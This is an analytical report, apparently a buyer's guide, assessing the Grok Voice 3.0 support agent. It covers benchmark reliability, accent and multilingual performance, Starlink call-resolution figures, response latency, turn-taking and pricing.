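Real attempts at the same scenario aren't independent in this way, because they share whatever makes it easy or hard. A surname that is hard to catch on the first attempt is still hard to catch on the second. At the other extreme, Grok might always pass 74% of the scenarios and always fail the rest, which would make its pass^3 74%. If the published score is pass@1, Grok's actual pass^3 must be between 41% and 74%.

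GPT-Realtime-1.5 had a pass@1 of 47%. If all scenarios had been equally hard for it, it would have passed about 96% of them at least once in five attempts and 2% in all five. It actually passed 71% at least once and 28% all five times, so some scenarios were clearly much harder for it than others.

The 28% is also somewhat too high. EVA-Bench raises each scenario's pass rate to the fifth power and averages the results, which tends to overstate reliability when there are so few attempts. A scenario with four passes out of five counts as 0.33 (0.8⁵) in the average, even though the agent failed once.

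Chance still had a large effect on scores. In the systems that Bogavelli and colleagues analyzed more closely, differences between attempts at the same scenario explained 40–80% of the variation on the conditions scored by AI judges. Differences between scenarios explained less than half of the variation on every measure.

A business can repeat a small set of its own calls five or ten times to see whether the agent always fails on the same quarter of problems or fails on any problem about one time in four. In the first case, the business can send calls about those problems to people. In the second, no type of call is safe, so the business needs a way to catch mistakes as they happen.

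### Accents and background noise

In their τ-Voice tests, Ray and colleagues found that an early Grok model, from December 2025, lost 38% of its clean-audio performance when callers had varied accents. Google's model was nearly unaffected. Overall, accents reduced performance more than noise or interruptions did.

The 38% is a relative loss, so a model that solved 50 of 100 calls on clean audio would solve 31 with accents. It probably doesn't apply to all three kinds of τ-Voice call. Across the full test, accents, noise and interruptions together cut the same Grok model's score from 51% to 38%, a relative loss of only about a quarter, and accents alone should not do more damage than all three combined. The larger figure may come from retail calls, the study's main focus, in which the agent has to collect many names, email addresses and order numbers.

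The accent may not explain the whole loss either. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that τ-Voice changes the caller's personality along with the accent, so an agent may have trouble with the caller's impatience as well as the unfamiliar pronunciation.

EVA-Bench keeps the personality the same. Bogavelli and colleagues repeated 90 of the scenarios with a French-accented caller, with coffee shop noise and with both:

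| Condition | Average change in task completion, cascades | Average change, speech-to-speech models |
|---|---|---|
| French accent | −10 points | No significant loss for any model |
| Coffee shop noise | −10 points | −4 points |
| Both | −19 points | Within 5 points |

A likely reason is that a cascade's language model receives only the transcript. But the speech-to-speech models' pass rate for experience still fell by 16 points with background noise, partly because they became worse at judging when to speak.

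These results offer only limited reassurance about Grok. The three speech-to-speech models came from OpenAI and Google, and the test used a single French-accented voice. The December 2025 Grok model was also sold as speech-to-speech, yet its performance fell by more than a third with accents, so that design doesn't guarantee that a model copes with them.

Version 3.0 scored 71.6% on τ-Voice with accents and noise, up from the December model's 51% on clean audio. That is a large gain, even though different testers ran the two tests. There is no score for 3.0 on the same calls without accents, so it is unclear how much worse the service is for callers who have them.

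Better transcription may account for some of the gain, since xAI said it had improved transcription in Grok Voice 2.0. The usual measure of transcription, word error rate, is the share of words the software gets wrong. This rate can be low even when an agent mishears one character of a confirmation code and makes the code useless.

EVA-Bench therefore measures how often cascades correctly transcribe key details such as names, codes and dates. Cascades that got fewer than 70% of these right completed 37% of their tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. Accuracy on these details correlated strongly with task completion (0.93), although the comparison included only seven cascades. A business testing Grok should use its own customers' surnames and account numbers, and count a single wrong character as a failure.

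### Calls in other languages

The most detailed multilingual results are for Grok Voice 1.0. Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Multilingual*, adapted 150 τ-Voice tasks to Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin and also ran them in English. Native speakers reviewed the callers' voices, the language rules and sample calls. The researchers compared Grok with two OpenAI and two Google configurations:

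| Measure | Grok Voice 1.0 | OpenAI and Google configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 75% | 36–56% |
| Agent's lines without a serious audible error | 80% | 91–94% |
| Agent's lines with unnatural phrasing (English excluded) | 43% | 30–38% |
| Calls in which the agent spoke for over 45 seconds at a stretch | 34% | 6–19% |
| Average call length | 24.7 minutes | 11.7–14.2 minutes |

Grok completed the most tasks in every language. Its scores in its best and worst languages differed by 8.7 points, the smallest gap of the five configurations. But it spoke less clearly than its rivals, and its calls lasted about twice as long, so many callers would have hung up long before the 25th minute.

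As in τ-Voice, the simulated callers read the agent's transcript, so errors in its speech couldn't make Grok fail a task. One in five of Grok's spoken lines contained a serious audible error. Across all the models, the most common errors were reading punctuation or formatting aloud, mispronouncing words, and getting numbers, dates or amounts wrong. On a real call, a wrong number, date or amount could leave a customer with the wrong refund or appointment date.

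Grok's 75% also isn't comparable with the 52.1% that Artificial Analysis gave the same model on τ-Voice, because the two tests used different tasks and simulated callers. Grok attempted each task only once, so small differences between its scores in different languages may be due to chance.

The other models' failures show why translating an agent's instructions isn't enough. Across all five configurations, task completion averaged 14.7 points lower in Korean than in English and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin. Much of the loss came from identity checks, where Korean and Chinese callers gave their family name first, as is customary, and agents often put the parts of the name in the wrong fields. The OpenAI and Google configurations found the right account in 81–85% of English calls but only 26–56% of Korean ones.

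ServiceNow extended its own test to nine languages in December, announcing the results in *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026). According to Le Fil IA, the six systems tested scored an average of 17 points lower on accuracy and 11 points lower on experience than in English. The average accuracy loss was 6 points in German, 26 in Korean and 35 in Japanese.

A high score in English did not guarantee a high score in other languages. Cartesia's system fell from 86% in English to 32% in Japanese, where a version of Google's Gemini 3.8 Live scored 50%. Cartesia's system passed only 7% of the scenarios in all nine languages, and no system passed more than 12%.

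Le Fil IA names three of the six systems, none of them a Grok model. Grok Voice 1.0's steady results across six languages are encouraging, but they don't cover Japanese, and version 3.0 may behave differently. A business that serves callers in several languages should test 3.0 in each one, with native speakers listening to the audio.

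## Reading the Starlink call figures

SpaceXSI relies on Starlink for evidence from real support calls. Riley reports from the company's October figures that Grok Voice answers about 20,000 Starlink calls a day in several languages and resolves roughly 70% of them without a human. One in four sales calls ends in a purchase.

These calls make up at most 1% of the "millions of conversations a day" that SpaceXSI cites for Tesla and SpaceX together, assuming "millions" means at least two million. Most of the rest must come from Tesla drivers, who use Grok for tasks such as checking their calendars, so we can learn little about customer support from the larger number.

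### Figures from April to October

SpaceXSI has published Starlink figures five times since April, and once gave two sets on the same page:

| Date in 2026 | Newest model | Calls | Handled without a human | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Grok Voice 1.0 | Not given | 70% of support inquiries | 20% of sales inquiries end in a purchase |
| July | Grok Voice 2.0 | Not given | "Significant increase" in a test | "Significant increase" in a test |
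| 19 August, article text | Grok Voice 2.0 | About 20,000 on weekdays, 10,000 on weekend days | Around 70% | About 24.5% on the English line |
| 19 August, highlighted figures | Grok Voice 2.0 | 15,000 on weekdays | 60% | 3,000 orders a week |
| 24 August | Grok Voice 2.0 | Over 15,000 a day "resolved" | Not given | Over 3,000 orders a week, including chat |
| October | Grok Voice 3.0 | About 20,000 a day | Roughly 70% | One in four sales calls ends in a purchase |

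The highlighted figures in xAI's August case study imply that Grok handles 9,000 calls on a weekday without a human, while those in the text imply 14,000. xAI doesn't explain the difference. The highlighted figures may be older, or they may be cautious minimums, since the company's post on X five days later used "over 15,000" and "over 3,000". The rate in August was probably between 60% and 70%.

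October's "20,000 calls a day" matches the weekday figure in the August text. If weekends are still half as busy, the average over a whole week is about 17,000 calls a day, and 70% of that is 12,000.

### Why the rate stayed near 70%

Between April and October, SpaceXSI released two new models, and its main benchmark scores rose. Its headline rate for Starlink didn't change.

The October figures probably describe the previous model. All three match the August text, with 24.5% rounded to one in four, and SpaceXSI published them on the day it released Grok Voice 3.0. Starlink could have tried 3.0 before the release, as it did with 2.0, but the company reported the result of the 2.0 trial in July, and the October coverage mentions no such comparison for 3.0. The 70% figure is therefore not good evidence of how well 3.0 resolves calls.

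In July, xAI said that an A/B test of versions 1.0 and 2.0 at Starlink had shown a "significant increase" in both containment and sales. An A/B test sends some callers to the old version and some to the new one over the same period. This is a sound method, but xAI gave no numbers, and "significant" can mean either large or unlikely to be due to chance. If August's call volume were split evenly for a week, each model would get about 60,000 calls, and a gain of only one percentage point would be statistically significant. Rounding to "around 70%" would hide that gain, as it would a rise from 68% to 72%.

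A larger share of harder calls could also hide an improvement. Suppose Grok Voice 1.0 contained 90% of billing calls and 50% of hardware calls, and Starlink got equal numbers of each. The overall rate would be 70%. If 2.0 contained 94% and 54%, but hardware calls now made up 60% of the total, the overall rate would still be 70%. SpaceXSI has never broken the rate down by type of call, so the published figures neither support this explanation nor rule it out.

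The measure may have changed too. In April, xAI gave the rate for "customer support inquiries". In August, it gave a rate for "voice containment" without saying which calls that covered, and both Riley and 杨 apply October's 70% to all of Starlink's calls, including sales. Finally, some callers will insist on a person however good the model is, so the rate has an upper limit, and 70% could be close to it.

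### The 15,000 "resolved" calls

On 24 August the company said on X that Grok Voice was helping Starlink "resolve over 15,000" support and sales calls a day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Voice is handling 15,000 Starlink calls a day at production scale* (2026) quotes the post. But 70% of October's 20,000 calls is 14,000, which would mean that Grok resolved fewer calls two months later, after a new release.

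The company probably wrote "resolve" when it meant "answer". Five days earlier, its case study gave 15,000 as the number of weekday calls, with 60% containment. If 15,000 is the number answered, human agents handled between 4,500 and 6,000 of them, depending on which containment rate is right. 24/7 Wall St. nevertheless describes Grok as handling the calls "without a human agent picking up the phone".

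Rounding could explain the gap instead, since 72% of 21,000 is just over 15,000. The way the company counts sales calls could also explain it. If a tenth of the 20,000 calls were about sales and all of those counted as resolved, the total would reach 14,600. But neither explanation works for a weekend day, when the line gets only about 10,000 calls in total.

### What the sales figures add

The sales rate is easier to interpret than the resolution rate because Starlink can count purchases. xAI also clearly defined a sale in April as a customer buying the service while still on the phone with Grok.

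The great majority of calls are probably about something other than a new order. At a conversion rate of 25%, 3,000 orders a week would take 12,000 sales calls, or about 10% of the line's 120,000 weekly calls. The true share could be lower, because the 3,000 orders include some placed by chat, or higher, because the case study also mentions "a few thousand" orders.

The rise from 20% in April to about 25% would mean roughly 600 extra orders a week at that volume. The model may not account for all of the rise, because better offers also make a product easier to sell over the phone. In February, Tesla North's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Now Taking Your Starlink Orders* (2026) reported that new customers in some US regions could get free equipment and professional installation. The July A/B test is stronger evidence, since callers to both versions should have had the same offers, but the size of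 the gain is unknown.

SpaceXSI also hasn't said how often human agents close a sale on the same line, or how many buyers later cancel. Many people who call a sales line are already leaning towards buying and might have ordered online anyway.

### How a contained call can go unresolved

Starlink's 70% appears to be a containment rate, so it leaves open whether the customer's problem went away.

SpaceXSI doesn't say how it counts calls that lead to a callback. Tech Newsday reported in April that a caller who prefers a person can give Grok a time and time zone, and a human agent will call back. The original call then ends without a human joining it, even though one handles the request later.

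Starlink has also offered another way to reach a person. Tesla North's *Starlink Finally Launches 24/7 Live Phone Support* (2026) describes separate hotlines in the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for customers who can provide the phone number on their account. Rivera's *How to Contact Starlink Customer Service* (2026) still listed them alongside the Grok line in May. A customer who gives up on Grok and dials a hotline could count as a success for Grok unless Starlink links the two calls. Customers with difficult problems may also go straight to a hotline, which would leave Grok with easier calls.

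An invented example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose 100 customers call about a problem:

- Grok solves the problem for 52 of them.
- Eight accept Grok's answer but call again within a week about the same thing.
- Six hang up before Grok has finished helping.
- Four book a callback from a person.
- Grok transfers the other 30 to a person.

| What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|
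| No transfer during the call | 70% |
| No transfer, callback or early hang-up | 60% |
| None of these, and no repeat call within a week | 52% |

All three rates describe the same calls. A rival that reported 60% by the strictest definition would be doing better than this agent, even though its published rate would look worse. Comparing Starlink's rate with that of another company's voice agent is therefore fair only if both use the same definition. Some vendors must define a resolution because they charge for each one. SpaceXSI (2026) puts the usual fee at $1 to $4 in *How SpaceXSI is using Grok Bot to scale customer support*. Grok Voice costs the same per minute whether or not it solves the problem, so its price doesn't depend on a definition.

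Before relying on Starlink's 70%, a buyer would need to know:

- **How Starlink defines "resolved".** In particular, do callbacks count, and does anyone check that the problem is gone?
- **How many customers call again within a week.** The count should include calls to the human hotline and messages in the app.
- **How many callers hang up early.** Some will have their answer already, so Starlink would need to look at when in the call they leave.
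- **How satisfied callers are.** Results are most useful if they cover contained and transferred calls separately, and if Starlink asks again a few days later.
- **What people call about.** An agent that does well on delivery dates may do badly on intermittent faults.
- **How often Grok gets a refund, credit or shipment wrong.** If 1% of 14,000 contained calls ended in such a mistake, Starlink would have 140 to correct every weekday.

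### What customers and journalists report

Outside evidence about Starlink's support is plentiful, but little of it concerns the Grok phone line.

Most of the evidence shows how poor Starlink's support was before Grok Voice. Fast Company's *We obtained nearly 1,000 complaints about SpaceX’s Starlink. Here’s what they reveal* (2026) draws on five years of complaints to the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator. According to Telecompetitor, about 36% of the complaints mention "support" and 28% mention "ticket", and many customers said they got only automated responses and couldn't reach a person by phone. The investigation was published in late April, so nearly all the complaints must predate Grok Voice 1.0. Customers who complain to a regulator are also unusually unhappy.

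Grok could be useful to Starlink even if it solves well under 70% of problems, partly because it answers the phone immediately. Rivera says that under the old system an online ticket usually gets a reply in a few days, and that some customers have reported waiting up to three weeks. A company whose staff already answer within a minute or two would gain much less.

More recent reports suggest support is still a weak point. Basenor's *Starlink's ACSI Debut* cites August reviews on the comparison site Allconnect that gave Starlink 3.9 out of 5 overall but only 2.8 for customer service. *Owners Say These Are The 5 Biggest Problems With Starlink*, published in November (deCourville, 2026), includes difficulty contacting support. Neither source separates the Grok line from tickets and other channels, and deCourville's list is a selection of complaints, not a survey.

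Tech Newsday describes an April test of the phone line in which a human agent followed up within minutes of a complaint about the service. That is encouraging, but one callback can't show how long customers usually wait. The only person at Starlink whom xAI quotes is Jeff Honeywell, the director of customer experience, who says that Grok has "transformed our customer interactions". He gives no figures, and his employer owns the product.

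The most specific customer reports are about discounts. According to Tech Times UK's *Starlink Users Turn to Elon Musk's Grok AI to Fight Rising Bills* (2026), PCMag reporter Jon Martindale asked Starlink's Grok support why new customers were paying less than he was, and whether he should cancel and sign up again under his wife's name. Grok took £24 off his £80 monthly bill, and the discount was still there when he checked later. A Reddit user said Grok had cut a $55 plan to $38.50 to match the price at a neighbor's address. Another customer claimed to have received a $250 credit.

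Martindale made his request in writing, so his experience shows what Starlink's text agent can do, not how well Grok Voice understands a caller. The other reports are unverified posts on social media.

Starlink had probably approved a standard discount for existing customers, which Grok then applied, rather than customers talking Grok into giving money away. The discounts of £24 off £80 and from $55 to $38.50 are both exactly 30%. Blake (2026), in *Existing Starlink Customers in Canada Can Get 30% Off Too*, reports the same percentage in Canada, and ADSLZone's *Starlink tiene descuentos ocultos para sus clientes* (2026) describes reductions of up to €17 for customers who ask in the app. The $250 credit doesn't fit this pattern and could be a mistake, a different offer or compensation for a fault.

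Containment is an incomplete measure of success, even when a discount is approved. If Martindale's lasts a year, it will cost Starlink £288, yet the conversation counts as contained because it needed no human. Starlink may still gain overall if he would otherwise have left. To find out, a business would have to compare the credits that its AI and human agents give to similar customers, and how many of those customers stay.

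### Why Starlink is a favorable case

A company's use of its own product can be good evidence. Starlink's customers call about real faults and bills, and according to xAI the agent also has to handle accents, interruptions and poor phone audio. If Grok regularly shipped dishes to the wrong address or drove away buyers, SpaceX would bear the cost. Starlink has kept using Grok for calls since the spring, which suggests that the agent is at least tolerable.

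But few other businesses could expect the same conditions. xAI says it built Grok Voice 1.0 in "tight collaboration" with partners like Starlink, so it could design the model with Starlink's calls in mind. Starlink also controls both the dish and the network, so the agent can run diagnostics during the call. A shop that sells other companies' appliances may have no way to do that. When something goes wrong, Starlink can also turn to engineers who work for the same parent company.

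SpaceX also has reasons to choose Grok that an outside buyer lacks. It owns the model, and a successful call center helps sell it. None of the published figures compare Grok with a rival model on Starlink's calls, so they can't show that Grok was the best choice even for Starlink.

The other customer stories that xAI linked from the Starlink page are about controlling Tesla cars, supplying voices for the developer platform Vapi and shopping through the delivery company Gopuff. SpaceXSI's other detailed support case is its own help desk, where the text-based Grok Bot works on tickets. SpaceXSI says tickets rose by 175% after its support team merged with that of Cursor, a coding tool it had acquired, and that it hired nobody to handle the increase. It estimates that it might otherwise have needed 200 more people. Like the Starlink case, this one comes from within the same group of companies,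 and it involves no phone calls. A buyer should ask SpaceXSI for a reference from an unaffiliated business with a similar support line, including the call counts behind any resolution rate.

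## Measuring response delay and turn-taking

On the usual benchmark, Grok Voice 3.0 takes an average of 0.81 seconds to produce its first audio, according to Artificial Analysis. That figure leaves out much of what happens on a phone call, and a caller who asks about a dish that isn't working may wait two to four seconds for an answer.

### What "under one second" measures

Time to first audio is the delay between the end of the caller's speech and the first sound of the reply. Artificial Analysis measures it by playing the model recorded questions from Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken puzzles that also counts toward its index, and averaging the delays. The questions are synthesized speech without mid-sentence hesitations, and the model has no customer records to look up. Any speech counts as the start of the reply, including a filler phrase such as "let me work that out".

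By this measure, the new model is slightly slower than the one it replaced:

| Model | Average time to first audio |
|---|---|
| Grok Voice 1.0 | 1.25 seconds |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 0.70 seconds |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 seconds |

xAI published the first two figures in July, crediting Artificial Analysis. Callers would hardly notice a difference of 0.11 seconds, and server load on the test days may explain some of it. Still, the big gain in speed came with version 2.0. July's benchmark table had a row for time to first audio, while the one in SpaceXSI's October launch post has none.

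Riley reports SpaceXSI's statement that 3.0 reached first audio about 40% faster than OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 on τ-Voice, a test of simulated support calls. Neither he nor 杨 gives the two times. The 40% may describe delays on the puzzles rather than on support calls, because GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra averages 1.34 seconds on the puzzles, and 0.81 is 40% less than that. 杨 describes a similar τ-Voice score at 40% lower latency as a new best balance between intelligence and speed, which would fit a chart plotting τ-Voice scores against puzzle response times.

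### Whether Grok leads its class

Calling Grok "class-leading" was defensible in October if the class means the most capable models from rival companies. The launch table compared Grok with GPT-Live-1 and the extended-thinking version of Gemini 3.8 Live, which takes 1.35 seconds. Some weaker models were as fast or faster. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, from February, also averages 0.81 seconds, and Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Dialog takes 0.63 seconds but gets only 69% of the puzzles right.

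By December, several strong models had overtaken Grok:

| Model | Speech-to-Speech Index | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live | 84.7 | 0.39 seconds |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 80.1 | 0.57 seconds |
| Phonic 1 | 88.9 | 0.61 seconds |
| Phonic 1.1 | 90.1 | 0.80 seconds |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 0.81 seconds |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 83.3 | 1.34 seconds |

Phonic 1 is faster than Grok and scores higher on the index. The fastest model on the leaderboard, Raon SpeechChat, starts speaking after 0.04 seconds but solves only 58% of the puzzles.

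### What a caller on the phone hears

OpenAI gives GPT-Live-1's turn-taking latency as 0.8 seconds, but the delay a caller experiences can be far from that figure. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) measured the delay from the listener's side. They had GPT-Live-1 and two cascaded systems negotiate freight rates in Spanish with a program that played a trucking company's side of the call from 47 recorded lines.

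Over 77 calls, GPT-Live-1 took a median of 2.44 seconds to begin a substantive reply. Its own timestamps showed a delay of about 0.8 seconds. Most of the rest, about 1.37 seconds, was the time the audio took to travel through OpenAI's service and back.

The cascades had median delays of 2.62 and 3.09 seconds. GPT-Live-1's lead over the faster one was small enough to be due to chance, so a single speech model doesn't guarantee a much shorter wait. The software running the cascades also understated the delay, by 9% in one case and 22% in the other, because it started timing late and stopped early. A business that relies on its agent's own dashboard could underestimate the wait for the same reason.

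*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) divides the delay in a cascade into five parts: deciding that the caller has finished, completing the transcript, getting the first text from the language model, synthesizing the first sound and playing it. A speech-to-speech model combines the middle three. The paper calls the total "time to first audio". A buyer comparing two vendors needs to know when each one starts and stops timing.

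A support call can add tool calls and a phone network. Suppose the Starlink customer finishes describing her fault, and the agent has to look up her account before it can answer:

| Part of the wait | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Silence before the agent decides she has finished | 0.50 | xAI's suggested setting for callers who pause mid-thought |
| Model response | 0.81 | Artificial Analysis' average for Grok Voice 3.0 |
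| Account lookup | 1.00 | Popoca Moran and colleagues found that a tool call added 0.9–1.1 seconds |
| Audio travel and playback | 1.37 | The same study's figure for GPT-Live-1 |
| Phone network | Not included | The study bypassed it |
| **Total** | **3.68** | |

She would wait about 3.7 seconds for her answer, more than four times the benchmark figure. A reply that needed no lookup would take 2.7 seconds. With Grok Voice 2.0's 0.70-second delay, she would wait only a tenth of a second less.

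These totals may be too high because the parts can overlap. Artificial Analysis presumably reaches Grok over the internet, so its 0.81-second figure should already include some travel time and may include some of the silence. If it included all of both, the wait with a lookup would be about 1.8 seconds. The travel time also comes from another company's service, which the researchers reached from a PC on Wi-Fi, while phone calls to Grok can go straight to SpaceXSI's servers.

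But the wait could also be longer. The tools in the freight study only checked prices and recorded terms, and a lookup in a slow customer database could easily take more than a second. The phone network would add more delay.

### How long a pause callers notice

Popoca Moran and colleagues cite research across ten languages in which the most common gap between one speaker and the next was 0 to 0.2 seconds. People can reply this quickly because they plan their answer while the other person is still talking. A caller can therefore probably notice a pause of 0.81 seconds, and will certainly notice one of 2.7 seconds.

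It is harder to say when a pause becomes a problem. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, if an agent is regularly slower than a human speaker, people find it sluggish, interrupt it more or lose interest. Callers may be more patient when they know the agent is looking something up. In EVA-Bench's breakdown of response times, Bogavelli and colleagues count a reply as late from 2.75 seconds, or from 4 seconds if it involves a tool call. The two replies in the Starlink example fall just within these limits. If the phone network added a tenth of a second, the reply without a tool call would be late.

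### Slow replies and how to time them

The average response delay can be low even when callers regularly wait through long silences. If an agent gives 19 replies after 0.8 seconds each and one after 6 seconds, the average is 1.06 seconds. The caller is more likely to remember the 6-second wait, and may hang up before it ends.

The 95th percentile, the delay that one reply in 20 exceeds, is a better guide. If these slow replies occur at random, a call with 20 replies has about a 64% chance of including at least one. In practice they probably cluster at busy times, so fewer calls would be affected, but those calls would have more slow replies.

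Artificial Analysis publishes only an average for each model, and combined figures can hide faults. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), which covers GPT-Live, describes dashboards that looked healthy overall while individual servers were failing. It also reports that sending a conversation to a distant data center could add delay at several points. A business should therefore test Grok from the regions where its callers live and during its busiest hours.

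A test of response delay should also count missing replies. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice systems on 100 recorded requests. Gemini Live 3.1 had the shortest average delay but never responded to 22 of the requests. LiveKit counts failures and timeouts in its own tests of language models. It also reports medians with 95th and 99th percentiles, and measures network time separately.

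A business can measure its callers' waits from recordings:

1. Call the agent from an ordinary phone and record both sides at the caller's end, on separate tracks. Playing the same recorded lines each time makes the calls easier to compare.
2. For every turn, mark when the caller stops speaking, when the agent makes its first sound and when it begins to give a useful answer.
3. Calculate the delay to the first sound and the delay to the useful answer.
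4. Find the median and the 95th percentile of each, separately for turns with and without tool calls. With 200 turns of one kind, the 95th percentile is roughly the tenth-slowest.
5. Count missing replies as failures. If the agent starts before the caller has finished, count an interruption and leave that turn out of the delays.

Step 5 matters because an interruption has a negative delay, which lowers the average and makes the agent look faster. For example, nine replies that start 1.2 seconds after the caller finishes and one that starts 0.8 seconds before would average one second.

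Software can do much of the marking. Popoca Moran and colleagues' program treats any 20-millisecond slice of the agent's audio above a set volume as speech, then skips sounds shorter than 0.6 seconds and brief acknowledgments such as "ok". For the two cascades, the medians from recordings were within 5 milliseconds of those from live timing. But a rule like this could count "let me pull up your account" as a substantive reply, so a person should check where the answer begins.

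### Speaking before there is an answer

A phrase such as "let me check that for you" shortens the silence but can delay the answer. In the Starlink example, the customer would hear the phrase after 2.7 seconds instead of waiting 3.7 seconds in silence. If the phrase lasted 1.5 seconds, the one-second lookup would finish while the agent was still talking, and the answer would start after 4.2 seconds, half a second later than without the phrase. Many callers would still prefer this because they would know the agent had heard them.

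Lin and colleagues' tests show that the time to first sound can be a misleading measure of response delay. Ultravox, an open-weight voice model, started speaking after 3.88 seconds on average, and Gemini Live 3.1 after 3.95. But Gemini gave its answer after 4.25 seconds, while Ultravox took 8.40. Ultravox opened with filler in 88% of its responses and usually spoke before it called a tool.

The Grok model from December 2025 used filler in 44% of its responses and took an average of 6.65 seconds to reach the answer. The tools in this test responded instantly, so slow databases didn't cause the delay. The requests often needed several tool calls, and the speakers hesitated and corrected themselves, which makes the test much harder than answering a clearly spoken puzzle. Grok has also improved since then.

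In 42% of cases, Grok also saved time by making tool calls before the speaker had finished. This is harmless for an account lookup but riskier when a caller asks for a flight to New York and then changes it to Boston. Grok completed only 29% of the tasks in which the speaker made such a correction. Early tool calls may not be the reason, since the other systems made fewer of them and also struggled with corrections.

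### Interruptions

In GPT-Live-1, the voice model itself decides many times a second whether to speak or listen, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). It has no separate silence detector, so a business doesn't have to choose between a short setting that cuts callers off and a long one that delays every reply. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) says that this design cut interruptions by almost 80% for the language-tutoring company Speak, compared with earlier systems, though this is one customer's result that OpenAI chose to publish.

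The December 2025 Grok model responded quickly but interrupted callers constantly. In τ-Voice, Ray and colleagues define the interruption rate as the number of times the agent speaks before the caller has finished, divided by the number of turns. The rate can exceed 100% because an agent can interrupt more than once in a turn.

| Model tested on τ-Voice | Response delay, realistic calls | Interruption rate, realistic calls | Interruption rate, clean calls |
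|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, December 2025 | 1.15 seconds | 84% | 44% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1.39 seconds | 14% | 1% |
| Google's Gemini Live 2.5 | 1.43 seconds | 21% | 7% |

Grok would have come first if judged on speed alone. Lin and colleagues found a much lower rate, 25.5%, for the same Grok model, but each of their speakers made a single request, while the callers on τ-Voice held whole conversations.

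Grok was better than OpenAI's model at ignoring the small sounds people make while listening. It kept talking through 93% of the callers' murmurs of "mm-hmm", compared with 2% for OpenAI's model. A support agent that mistakes such a sound for an answer could issue a refund or cancel an order without the caller's consent. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' study, an "ok" spoken over the agent led to a recorded agreement in 3 of 15 calls with one cascade and 2 of 15 with the other, but never with GPT-Live-1.

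SpaceXSI's evidence that 3.0 handles conversation well is its score of 97.0% on Full Duplex Bench, against 94.9% for GPT-Live-1. Artificial Analysis runs part of this benchmark, using short audio samples to test four skills:

- **Pauses:** the model stays quiet while the speaker pauses.
- **Turn-taking:** it responds when the speaker has finished.
- **Interruptions:** it deals with a question or change of topic that cuts into its reply.
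- **Listening sounds:** it keeps talking when the speaker says something like "yeah" or "mm-hmm".

Grok has improved a lot on this test. Version 1.0 scored 77.8% and version 2.0 scored 95.1%, so most of the improvement came in July. Its lead over GPT-Live-1 is much less significant, because GPT-Live-1 scores 97.3%, slightly more than Grok, when it uses another OpenAI model, Sol, in place of Astra. In December Grok was fifth on the leaderboard. The top model, StepAudio 3 Realtime, scored 98.9% but takes an average of 8.83 seconds to start answering a puzzle, so a high score on this test doesn't guarantee a quick reply.

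Full Duplex Bench results also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI says GPT-Live-1 beats GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points, but in Artificial Analysis' version, GPT-Realtime-2.1 scores 95.7%, slightly more than GPT-Live-1 with Astra.

If a call had 20 moments as difficult as the test samples, and the model handled each one correctly 97% of the time, it would have a 46% chance of making at least one mistake. Most moments in a real call are easier, but callers who are elderly, upset or reading out a serial number pause often. A business with many such callers should run the same test calls with the silence setting at 300 and 500 milliseconds, and compare how many interruptions the longer setting prevents with how much delay it adds.

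## Working out what a call costs and comparing prices

Grok Voice 3.0 costs $0.08 a minute, or $4.80 an hour, so a six-minute support call costs $0.48 in model time. Grok is cheaper than OpenAI's most capable voice models but more expensive than Google's, although SpaceXSI claims it costs less than "other frontier models". On most support lines, the share of calls the agent resolves will affect the total bill more than the price per minute.

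### From five cents to eight

When xAI opened its voice technology to developers in December 2025, it charged a flat $0.05 a minute. It put OpenAI's price at $0.10 and called that figure "a highly conservative blended estimate". xAI's product page, *Grok Voice*, still listed $0.05 in June 2026. In July, xAI released Grok Voice 2.0 at $0.08, and it kept that price for 3.0.

Businesses using the grok-voice-latest alias automatically began paying 60% more on 5 August (Kharisma, 2026, *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 pricing*). The monthly bill for a line that uses 10,000 minutes rose from $500 to $800. Kharisma works for eesel, which sells AI helpdesk software, but the arithmetic follows from xAI's published rates.

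### What SpaceXSI charges for

With the default settings, SpaceXSI charges for the whole session, including time when a tool is running or nobody is speaking, according to the price page that xAI updated in September. A caller who spends two minutes looking for a serial number adds $0.16 to the cost of the call. xAI's older documentation, *Voice Agent API*, described billing by "audio duration", so cost estimates from before the change may leave out silence.

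Push-to-talk sessions are cheaper because SpaceXSI charges only for the audio sent and received, but they suit an app with a talk button better than a phone line. A business should also check that its software closes the session when a staff member takes over, because leaving it open through a ten-minute conversation would add $0.80.

Several extras come on top. The tool and phone rates below are the ones Kharisma listed in August:

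| Extra | Price |
|---|---|
| Text message that the business's software sends to the model | $0.004 each |
| Phone number from SpaceXSI | $0.01 a minute |
| Web search or search of X | $0.005 each |
| Search of the business's uploaded documents | $0.0025 each |
| Search of an attachment | $0.01 each |
| Storage for uploaded documents | $0.10 per gibibyte a day |

When the agent looks up an account in the business's own system, the result doesn't count as a text message. Kharisma's list has no fee for such lookups, so the business should pay only for the time they take. The older xAI page listed function calls among the tools xAI charged for, so a buyer should check this on the first invoice.

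Kharisma prices a six-minute call with two web searches, one document search, three text messages and a SpaceXSI phone number at $0.5645, about 18% more than the model time alone. Most of the difference is the charge for the phone number. A business that brings its own number avoids that charge but pays its own carrier.

The default limit of ten simultaneous sessions may matter more than the extras. Ten sessions can handle at most 100 six-minute calls an hour, and fewer in practice because calls don't arrive evenly. SpaceXSI grants higher limits on request.

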